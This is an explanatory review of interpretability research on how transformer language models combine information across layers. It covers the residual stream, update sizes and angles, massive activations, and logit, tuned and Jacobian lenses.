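# How information is integrated across depth in transformer language models

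## The residual stream and the patterns a signal can follow across layers

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words, and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token that could come next.

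Researchers who study integration across depth look at what happens to a particular piece of information as it passes through the layers. Many layers may each add a little of it. One layer may write it, and the others may leave it unchanged. Some layers may also write it and later ones remove it, so that it is absent at both the first layer and the last. A measurement at layer 20 has to be interpreted differently in each case.

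### How the layers add up

The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. Its starting value comes from the embedding, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry, and its value after a layer is called the hidden state. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from the residual streams of earlier positions, in proportions that depend on their content. The feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time.

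Before either sublayer does its work, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length. In the usual design, pre-norm, only the copy that the sublayer reads goes through this step, while the stream itself stays as it was. Write h(0) for the embedding and h(l) for the hidden state after layer l. In the equations of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, renumbered so that the first layer is layer 1, layer l computes

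a(l) = Attention( Norm( h(l−1) ) )

h′(l) = h(l−1) + a(l)

m(l) = FeedForward( Norm( h′(l) ) )

h(l) = h′(l) + m(l)

What the layer adds in all, its update, is u(l) = h(l) − h(l−1) = a(l) + m(l). The last hidden state of a model with L layers is therefore h(L−1) + u(L), which is h(L−2) + u(L−1) + u(L), and so on down to the bottom:

h(L) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)

A final matrix, the unembedding, multiplies Norm(h(L)) to give one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and another function turns these scores into probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the same sum in more detail, with a separate term for each attention head, several of which run in parallel, and one for the feed-forward sublayer.

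The terms of the sum are not independent, because each layer computes its update from everything below it. Subtracting u(5) from the final hidden state therefore differs from deleting layer 5, which would also change all the later updates.

How a signal travels across layers also depends on the model's design. *SiameseNorm* (2026) compares pre-norm and post-norm models, and explains that post-norm models normalise the stream itself after each addition. Each layer therefore rescales everything that earlier layers wrote. Some newer designs, including those in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), replace the fixed sum and learn which earlier outputs each layer should read.

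Treating the residual stream as an object in its own right goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it as a communication channel between layers. Information added to the stream stays there unless another layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues expected space in the stream to be in high demand because, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They suggested that some components may delete what others wrote, perhaps because of this demand. They had seen hints of this in feed-forward neurons that write roughly the negative of what they read, and in attention heads that look mostly at the current token and may do the same.

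### A running sum is not yet an accumulating signal

This literature tends to conflate the claim that the hidden state is a running sum with the claim that a particular signal accumulates across layers. The first is true of every pre-norm model by construction, trained or untrained, on any text, but the second can be tested only by measuring the signal.

A signal here means a number read from each hidden state in the same way at every layer. The simplest kind is the projection on a fixed direction v, that is, s(l) = v·h(l). Because a projection respects addition, it has its own running sum:

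s(L) = s(0) + v·u(1) + v·u(2) + … + v·u(L)

The terms in this formula can have either sign, so they may all be positive or they may cancel completely. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) obscures this when it says that the additive form ensures that "information is preserved" and that the stream "accumulates monotonically". The number of terms only grows, but their sum along any given direction can shrink at every step.

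Updates in real models partly cancel. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, averaged the cosine similarity between the updates of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.) The average was around −0.2 in five of seven model families. For two updates of equal length, this means the second undoes about a fifth of the first, so most of what a layer writes survives the next layer.

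Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, hidden states at different layers can resemble each other even when the updates are unrelated, and this similarity is easy to mistake for a finding. Suppose, ignoring the embedding, that every layer writes an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others. The hidden state after layer 40 still contains everything that was there after layer 30, so the two are similar despite ten layers of new material. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) derive a reference value from this case in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They compare hidden states across layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and overall scale, and condense the scores into an "effective depth" between 1 (all layers alike) and L (all unrelated).

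For the imagined stack, the similarity between layer l and a later layer m is l/m, so it is 0.75 for layers 30 and 40. The effective depth is then 2L/(L+1), which stays below 2 however many layers the model has. Fifteen of the sixteen real models had effective depths 20 to 44 per cent lower than this, which Gahtan and colleagues attribute largely to updates that correlate with one another. An effective depth of 1.5 on this measure does not mean that thirty of a model's 32 layers are idle.

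The stream is normalised before it reaches a sublayer. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by its length and multiplies by a constant, giving √d · x/‖x‖, where d is the number of dimensions. LayerNorm, the older variant, first subtracts the average of the entries. In both, multiplying x by any positive number leaves the result unchanged, as *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) spells out for a proof about image generators. A sublayer therefore receives the direction of the stream but not its length.

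Suppose a signal has the value 3 in a hidden state of length 5. After division by the length, the next sublayer receives 3/5, or 0.6. Later layers then add material of length 12 at right angles to both the hidden state and the signal's direction. The hidden state now has length 13 (since 5² + 12² = 13²). The signal's raw projection is still 3, but a sublayer further up receives 3/13, about 0.23. The normalised projection has fallen by more than half, though no layer wrote anything against the signal. Both values are correct, since the raw projection tracks what the layers wrote and the normalised one tracks what the next sublayer or the unembedding receives.

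Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a given update turns a short residual stream vector much more than a long one. An update of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees. If the stream has length 10, the turn is under 6 degrees. Since the stream usually lengthens with depth, updates of equal length at layers 5 and 50 need not have equal effects.

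### Four patterns and a six-layer example

In *accumulation*, a signal grows because many layers add contributions of the same sign. Much work on factual recall is based on the idea that layers do this, for example by successively adding facts about a person to the representation of the person's name.

In *persistence*, one layer or a few write the signal and the rest carry it unchanged. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, describes the ideal case, in which every layer writes only to components that are still zero, so each component gets its value once and all later layers can read it. Trained models don't have enough components to do this.

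In *oscillation*, a signal repeatedly rises and falls because successive contributions cancel. A *local signal* exists only in a band of layers. Local signals would result from the clean-up that Elhage and colleagues suspected. A LessWrong post, *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory*, documents cases in which particular attention heads and feed-forward sublayers clear out information that only the early layers use.

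The table compares the four patterns numerically in a toy model with six layers and a signal that starts at zero. The absolute values of the contributions total 6 in every row, so the layers write the same amount each time.

| Pattern | Contributions of layers 1 to 6 | Signal after each layer | Net change ÷ total change | Largest layer's share | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
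| Persistence | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oscillation | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0/6 = 0 | 1/6 | 5 |
| Local signal | 0, 0, 3, −3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0/6 = 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Net change is the absolute difference between the final and starting values. Total change is the sum of the absolute contributions. The largest layer's share is the largest absolute contribution divided by total change. The count of sign changes ignores zeros. These statistics are illustrative, not standard measures from the literature.

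None of the three statistics distinguishes all four patterns on its own. The ratio of net to total change is 1 for both accumulation and persistence, and 0 for both oscillation and the local signal. The largest layer's share is 1/6 for both accumulation and oscillation. The number of sign changes is the same for accumulation, where six layers build the signal, and persistence, where a single layer writes it. Combining the largest layer's share with either of the other two statistics separates all four patterns, but combining the ratio with the number of sign changes does not separate accumulation from persistence.

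Together, the ratio and the largest share distinguish only clean cases. If the oscillating row is reordered as 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, both statistics stay the same, but the signal now climbs to 3 and comes back down once, which makes it a broad local signal. Counting sign changes would distinguish the two orderings, but noisy data would require a threshold so that a reversal of 0.01 doesn't count as a full one.

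The pattern that appears also depends on where the signal is measured. Recording it only after layers 2, 4 and 6 would show a flat line at zero for both the oscillation and the local signal. Measuring once per layer can likewise hide changes within a layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that feed-forward sublayers tend to oppose the output of the attention sublayer before them, and a profile with one point per layer misses any cancellation between the two.

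### Why it matters which layer does what

A forward pass runs once through the stack of layers and produces one token. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model must first identify John Lennon and then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. If layers around the 20th store the first fact and layers around the 10th store the second, Lennon's name becomes available only after the forward pass has gone through the layers that store the second.

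To combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, a model needs the first fact stored in earlier layers than the second, but this order is not enough. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B pairs of invented facts, training the first fact of each pair into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24. The model still could not combine them without writing out the intermediate step. Misplaced facts also could not explain the failure under ordinary training, where accuracy was at chance, because about half the pairs would fall in the right order even if the facts were placed at random.

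Readouts of intermediate layers sometimes show the expected sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the final answer to two-step questions emerged in the middle-to-upper layers. In a model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the answer began to gain probability only after layer 5, which the study treats as the border between the two steps.

But the order in which information becomes decodable does not always match the order in which the model computes it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in a chain became decodable at the last token of the question. For three-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the two intermediate entities became decodable on average at layers 17.8 and 15.3, and the final answer at layer 4.6. This does not violate the rule about dependence. It suggests that the model often reaches the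 answer without first computing the intermediate entity, or that the decoding method detects some entities late.

How many steps fit into one pass? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. Their upper bound is 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, so the larger model has about 27 times the parameters and 2.6 times the serial depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a similar count in a standard transformer:

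depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Again, d is the width of the stream and S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the result is 32 × 78 = 2,496. Doubling the number of layers doubles this result, while doubling the width increases it by about 5 per cent.

A model can get around the depth limit by generating tokens. An output token is fed back into the first layer, and in a standard transformer this is the only way a late layer's result can reach an early layer. Looped models instead raise the limit by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, so their depth is the depth of the block times the number of repetitions.

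### Depth and token position

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward along the text. Only attention moves it forward. At each layer, a position can use what earlier positions held at that same layer, but not what higher layers computed at those positions.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if a model has to track something that changes with every token, and each new state depends on the one before, then each state must sit in a higher layer than the last, until no layers remain. In their example, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A model may settle on "river bank" only at, say, the sixth layer, and then the first five layers at every later token cannot use that reading. They note that some tracking problems need far fewer layers because several updates can collapse into one. For certain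 formal languages, a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough.

Attention makes a depth profile (a plot of a measurement against layer number) ambiguous. A signal at the last token that jumps at layer 18 and then stays at that level looks like persistence, but an attention head may have copied it from an earlier token, where it had built up gradually over a dozen layers. A curve measured at one position can therefore mix two different processes, integration across depth and integration across positions.

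In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) use short stories about family relations to measure separately when an answer becomes readable and where the information behind it sits at that point. For the first, they read off the model's provisional answer at the last token, layer by layer. For the second, they change one relation in the story and test at which layers and tokens restoring the original hidden state brings the original answer back.

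### What each kind of evidence can answer

Studies of depth measure different things, and *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely brought these measures together across many models and tasks. The length and direction of updates show how far each layer moves the hidden state and whether neighbouring layers move it in opposing directions, but not what information the updates carry. Researchers use lenses and probes to study that content. A lens maps an intermediate hidden state to scores over the vocabulary, which estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on hidden states to test whether a property can be recovered at a layer, regardless of whether the model uses it.

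Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out how it uses a signal. They remove layers, reorder them, or replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another run (patching), and then see how the output changes. The Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in one hidden state on a later one, shows whether the layers in between amplify the change, pass it on or damp it. The most direct way to test why a pattern exists is to train models that combine their layers differently and see whether the pattern disappears.

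## What the size and direction of layer updates show

The easiest evidence about depth to collect comes from a single forward pass. Researchers run a text through the model, save the hidden states and compute the updates. They don't need labels and don't have to train or alter the model. The results describe only the vectors' lengths and directions.

### Five measurements

The measurements below recur throughout this literature. Double bars stand for the length of a vector, which papers usually call its norm.

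| Measurement | Formula | What it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | ‖h(l)‖ | The overall size of the hidden state |
| Relative size of an update | r = ‖u(l)‖ / ‖h(l−1)‖ | How much a layer writes, compared with what is already there |
| Cosine between update and stream | c = cos( u(l), h(l−1) ) | Whether the layer writes along the stream, against it or across it |
| Turn of the hidden state | Angle between h(l−1) and h(l) | How far the layer changes the stream's direction |
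| Turn between updates | Angle between u(l) and u(l+1) | Whether the next layer carries on in the same direction |

Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine near zero to mean that the layer writes new content, a negative cosine that it erases content already in the stream, and a positive cosine that it strengthens that content.

The relative size r and the cosine c together fix how a layer changes the length and direction of the stream:

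‖h(l)‖ = ‖h(l−1)‖ · √(1 + 2rc + r²)

tan(turn) = r · √(1 − c²) / (1 + rc)

An update half as long as the stream and at right angles to it lengthens the stream by 12 per cent and turns it by 27 degrees. If the update points the same way as the stream, it lengthens the stream by 50 per cent and does not turn it. If the cosine between the update and the stream is −0.25, the stream turns by 29 degrees and its length stays the same.

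Many studies instead report the cosine between successive hidden states, which barely registers small updates. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found it to be very high between all neighbouring layers and often close to 1. *GatePrune* (2025), a paper on removing attention layers, shows why with a short expansion. For small updates, this cosine falls short of 1 by only about r²(1 − c²)/2, where r is the length of the update relative to the stream and c is the cosine between the two. An update a tenth as long as the stream therefore lowers the cosine by 0.005 if it is at right angles to the stream, and not at all if it is parallel.

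*Write Back the Δ* (2026) compared hidden states at every pair of depths over 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. It found that neighbouring states were highly similar, but that the changes added up over depth. For example, if each layer wrote an update 30 per cent as long as the stream and at right angles to everything before it, neighbouring states would have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but states twenty layers apart would have a similarity of only 0.42.

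### Why the stream gets longer

One early observation of growth in the residual stream came from GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Excluding the first token, the stream's length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total.

The growth of the stream can badly understate how much the layers write, because it depends on the direction of each update as well as its size. To lengthen the stream by 4.5 per cent, an update pointing exactly along it has to be 4.5 per cent as long as the stream, while an update at right angles has to be about 30 per cent as long, since √(1 + 0.3²) is roughly 1.045.

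We should expect some growth from addition alone. Figliolia and Millidge point out that even updates at right angles to the stream lengthen it, so only updates that systematically point against it could stop the growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) works out the case of independent updates that all have length 1. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared length after L layers is L, and the length is about √L.

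Square-root growth slows with depth. The eleventh layer adds 4.9 per cent to the stream's length and the forty-first only 1.2 per cent. Steady growth of 4.5 per cent per layer therefore requires later layers to write longer updates, and in GPT-2 XL the outputs of both sublayers do get longer with depth. Franke and colleagues suggest that training might produce this because a layer needs an output of length roughly √L to overwrite what L earlier layers have left in the stream. If updates of equal length all point the same way, the stream grows in proportion to the number of layers. Figliolia and Millidge describe nearly linear growth early in training, when layer outputs still point roughly along the original embedding.

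The stream's growth also reduces the relative size of updates. If the updates are independent and equally long, their relative size is one over the square root of the number of layers below, which gives 0.32 at layer 11 and 0.16 at layer 41. A gentle decline is therefore the default and doesn't show that later layers do less. Csordás and colleagues expected such a decline because, before training, every sublayer receives an input of standard length and so produces outputs of the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

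### A break near the middle of Llama

Csordás and colleagues measured the relative size of layer updates in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems. The relative size stays roughly level through the first half of the model, then drops sharply around the middle, especially in the attention sublayers. It rises again in the last few layers. If the updates were independent and equal in length, their relative size would fall fastest in the earliest layers, so this does not explain a plateau followed by a drop.

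The cosine between each layer's update and the stream also changes around the middle of the network. It is near zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that the layer is gathering context from nearby tokens. It is then mostly positive for a stretch, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive again from around the middle. They interpret this as the model replacing content during much of its first half and reinforcing existing content in its second.

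The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 show the same drop in relative size. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the later layers' contributions hold steadier, especially in the 14B model, and in the 32B model the early layers contribute less than the late ones. Csordás and colleagues found the cosine profile to be consistent across all the Llama and Qwen models they tested. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that the cosine goes from positive to negative and back to positive across several model sizes, with the last switch at a stable relative depth. The change of sign therefore seems to hold across models more consistently than the drop in size. However, results from ten mathematics problems are weak evidence about other kinds of text.

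Csordás and colleagues give two caveats about their interpretation of the cosine. First, under the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than the stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, so a new feature may have a non-zero cosine with the stream simply because it overlaps with an old one. Second, a layer may write new content while it erases or strengthens old content, and the cosine does not show the new content.

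The cosine between a layer's update and the stream can be misleading when features differ in size or when one update combines several writes. Suppose the stream consists of feature A with length 10 and feature B with length 1, at right angles to each other. A layer that deletes B completely has a cosine of only −0.1, close to the value for new content. A layer that shortens A by a tenth, without deleting either feature, has a cosine of −0.995. If that second layer also writes a new feature of length 3, nine tenths of the update's squared length is new, but the cosine is still −0.31 and the layer is classified as erasing.

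If c is the cosine between an update and the residual stream, the share of the update's squared length that lies along the stream is c². At a cosine of 0.2 this share is 4 per cent, and the labels "strengthening" and "erasing" describe only that part of the update. Strengthening the whole stream evenly would not change what the next sublayer receives, because normalisation removes the overall scale.

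Curth and colleagues applied the same two measurements to several model families and took a lower cosine as a sign of more novel computation. In almost all the Pythia models (an open series from the research group EleutherAI), the cosine was markedly lower for stories that required more reasoning steps. On the reading above, however, a lower cosine could indicate either new content, as in a fall from 0.2 to zero, or erasure, as in a fall from zero to −0.2.

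### Small, even turns and three accounts of depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) uses angles to choose between three accounts of how models use their layers.

In *compositional assembly*, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it. Simple inputs should then need fewer layers, so their hidden states should stop changing early. A deep model and a shallow one should also resemble each other at the same layer number, and the deep model's extra layers should add new features.

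In *procedural assembly*, the layers take small steps along a smooth path, as short straight lines approximate a curve. A deeper model takes shorter steps. Because the path is smooth, each step should point in nearly the same direction as the one before.

In *ensemble averaging*, many layers make rough estimates of the same overall change, and their errors partly cancel. A deeper model again has smaller updates, since each layer contributes a smaller share. But neighbouring updates should have little in common, because each consists largely of error specific to its layer.

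Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the hidden state, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn it by close to 90 degrees, and most middle layers turn it by similar, smaller amounts. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the turns are spread evenly over the middle layers, roughly matching an idealised profile of 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer. For the other 0.4 per cent, the hidden state hardly turns at all after the early layers. Compositional assembly predicts this behaviour for easy inputs, but the tokens that Liu and colleagues inspected in this group were the first tokens of documents.

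Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which a middle layer turns the stream is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This also counts against compositional assembly, in which extra layers would perform new computations. The angle between neighbouring updates is typically large, which does not fit a smooth path. Ensemble averaging is the remaining explanation. Qwen 2.5 gave similar results, but OPT, an older series from Meta, agreed only in part. On average, its last layer does not turn the stream far, and its two groups of tokens lie close together.

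Turning a vector by 26 degrees takes an update at least 43 per cent as long as the vector itself, so these layers still make substantial updates. Liu and colleagues also found that the middle layers change the stream's length little. If the length stayed exactly constant, a turn of 26 degrees would require a cosine of −0.22 between the update and the stream. A negative cosine can therefore arise when a layer scales down all earlier content slightly while adding its own, without selectively erasing any feature.

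The step from weakly correlated updates to ensemble averaging is less secure. Directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always about 90 degrees apart, and *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this as its baseline for turns between updates. A small departure from the baseline can still matter a great deal when many layers share it. For n updates of length 1 with an average cosine of ρ between pairs, the squared length of the sum is

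n + n(n − 1)ρ

With 22 updates and ρ = 0.1, this is about 68, of which 22 comes from the updates' own lengths and 46 from the similarity between them. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which few readers would notice on a plot, so a faint signal could accumulate across layers whose updates look unrelated. The angle between neighbouring updates doesn't show whether this happens, because updates from layers further apart may agree more or less than neighbours do. Patrawala and colleagues' average cosine of −0.2 between neighbours, which may point to oscillation, has the same limitation.

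Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no calibrated reference for these angles in language models. They used small trained networks and a fit of prediction error against depth to choose between the last two accounts. They also allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. Turns of equal size are compatible with this, since two groups can turn the stream equally far while doing different jobs.

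The order of averaging also affects the measured angles. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) reports much smaller turns between updates than Liu and colleagues do: 0.27 to 0.31 radians (about 15 to 18 degrees) for variations in wording and 0.71 to 0.83 radians (about 41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning and analogy prompts. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a more curved path reflects more complex computation. But they averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt before computing the updates, while Liu and colleagues computed angles for each token. Averaging first cancels much of what differs between tokens, so the average can follow a smoother path than any single token. The study used 150 short prompts and three small models. In prompts of five to fifteen tokens, one token with an unusually long vector could also dominate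 the average.

### A few enormous numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of entries in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. They count an entry as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry they list is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

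Massive activations appear abruptly. In Llama 2 7B they emerge at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to individual sublayers. One or two early sublayers write the extreme values, and one or a few late sublayers cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In between, the other sublayers' contributions to the same dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the residual stream alone carries the values through the middle of the model.

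A single token with a massive activation can distort an average over tokens. Suppose that 99 tokens have streams of length 10 and the first token has one of length 3,000. The average length is then about 40, four times the typical value. When a late layer cancels the massive activation, the average falls back to about 10. A plot of the average would show the stream shrinking by three quarters at that layer, even though the layer did nothing unusual to the other 99 tokens.

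Real models reach these proportions. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured six models on GSM8K, the dataset Csordás and colleagues used, and saw the length of the first token's hidden state jump by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. That token then dominates the table of hidden states, which looks as if it had collapsed onto a single direction. When they removed the first feed-forward sublayer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the length of its hidden state stayed at most twice that of the others and the apparent collapse disappeared.

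The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Gahtan and colleagues found that the effective depth of Llama 3.1 8B was 24 per cent below their reference for unrelated updates, and 41 per cent below it without the first token. Gemma 3 12B was the only one of their sixteen models above the reference, and it moved below it under every correction they tried.

Massive activations can distort average relative sizes much more than average cosines. Cosines lie between -1 and 1, so one token in a hundred can shift their average by at most 0.02. The size of an update relative to the stream has no upper limit, so if a layer writes an update of length 3,000 to a stream of length 10, that single token adds 3 to an average over 100 tokens. Massive activations arise and vanish near the first and last layers, so they would distort a profile there. They are a poor explanation for a drop in the middle of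 Llama or for a change of sign in the cosine.

Constant entries probably explain the 0.4 per cent of tokens in Liu and colleagues' small group. When two or three such entries make up nearly all of a vector's length, ordinary updates can barely change its direction. The stream then appears to have stopped changing, even if the layers are still writing to the other dimensions.

Leaving out the first token or using medians removes much of this problem. A fixed list of dimensions to exclude would not carry over between models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds and found no overlap among the runs' three largest dimensions.

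Other dimensions have moderately large values at many tokens, so dropping the first token doesn't remove their effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between hidden states in the language models of the time, although they did not drive the models' behaviour. The paper proposes standardising each dimension before comparing vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified ten dimensions in Llama 2 7B that are large across many tokens, and none of them carries massive activations, so the two problems are separate.

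### What the geometry leaves out

Rotating every hidden state and every update in the same way leaves all five measurements unchanged, but it would scramble the predictions because the unembedding matrix assigns tokens to particular directions. Lengths and angles therefore cannot show what information an update carries. A layer that raises the score of "Paris" and one that raises the score of "Rome" may write updates with the same lengths and angles.

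The size of an update also does not show how much the model depends on it. Layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B make smaller relative updates than earlier layers, but when Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers, skipping a later one changed the predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) tried to separate the routine part of an update from the rest. For each hidden state, Yoo fitted a simple map that predicts the same token's state at the next layer, using similar hidden states as examples. The predicted update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the real one. The part the map missed often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update. Yoo then replaced the real state with the predicted one and ran the remaining layers. The larger the missed part, the more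 the output changed, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in the small DistilGPT2.

Yoo concludes that the functionally important computation is concentrated in the missed part. The correlation alone does not establish this, because larger disturbances tend to change the output more, whatever they consist of. Comparing the effect with that of random disturbances of the same size would be a fairer test.

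Massive activations show the opposite mismatch, since they are the largest entries in the model's residual stream but carry almost no information about the input text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent, so the model depends on them. Setting them instead to their average values over other texts did not change accuracy.

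## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

Lenses estimate in words what a hidden state is about, which lengths and angles cannot show. Each lens replaces the remaining layers with something simpler. The three main lenses use different replacements, which affects both the results and the layer at which they appear.

### Three ways to skip the remaining layers

Write W for the unembedding matrix and softmax for the function that turns logits into probabilities. As Curth and colleagues write out, the model's actual prediction, seen from layer l, is

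softmax( W · Norm( h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L) ) )

The *logit lens*, which dates from 2020, drops the later updates:

softmax( W · Norm( h(l) ) )

The logit lens treats the skipped layers as if they returned the hidden state unchanged. Its result would also be exact if those layers only lengthened the state, because normalisation discards length. The logit lens needs no training, but it often fails in the lower layers. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, applied it to a sample text in the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

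Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

softmax( W · Norm( A(l)·h(l) + b(l) ) )

The matrix A(l) and the fixed vector b(l), called the bias, form an affine map. The tuned lens uses this map because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next, according to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation. Training starts from the identity, where the tuned lens equals the logit lens, and then adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. Using the tuned lens thus assumes that one affine map per layer, the same for every text, can predict the output of the skipped layers.

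The *Jacobian lens* comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its Claude models. For a passage of text, they compute how a small change in the hidden state at position t would change the final hidden state at t and at every later position t′. They average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which leaves one matrix per layer:

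J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

The lens then uses this matrix in place of the skipped layers:

softmax( W · Norm( J(l)·h(l) ) )

Setting J(l) to the identity gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a token ranks high if the hidden state tends to make the model produce it at the current position or a later one. Averaging over many passages removes what is specific to how the model uses a concept in any one passage. The method assumes that the effect of a whole hidden state can be extrapolated from that of a small change, and that the average context represents the current one well enough.

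| Lens | What it applies to the hidden state | Where this comes from | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | No fitting | What the model would predict if it stopped here |
| Tuned lens | An affine map for each layer | Training to match the final prediction | What the model will predict at this position |
| Jacobian lens | A matrix for each layer | Averaged effects of small changes | What the state disposes the model to produce, now or later |

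Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens for their family stories because they wanted to know how close each hidden state was to one from which the answer can be read directly, not what it would become after further processing. Training a correction does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image tokens of four models that process both images and text. The lenses raised the share of interpretable readouts in one model, by at most 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it in the other three.

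### When the final prediction becomes readable

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. The KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final prediction starts to fall around the middle of the model, and their top five tokens increasingly overlap. These changes begin where the layers' updates become smaller relative to the residual stream and their cosine similarity with it turns positive. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probability distribution for the current token.

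The two curves show that the hidden state approaches its final form in the second half of the network. They are weaker evidence about when the model computes the answer, because the logit lens cannot detect a prediction that isn't yet in the output format. A model that computed its answer by layer 30 and converted it into the output format over the next forty layers could produce the same curves.

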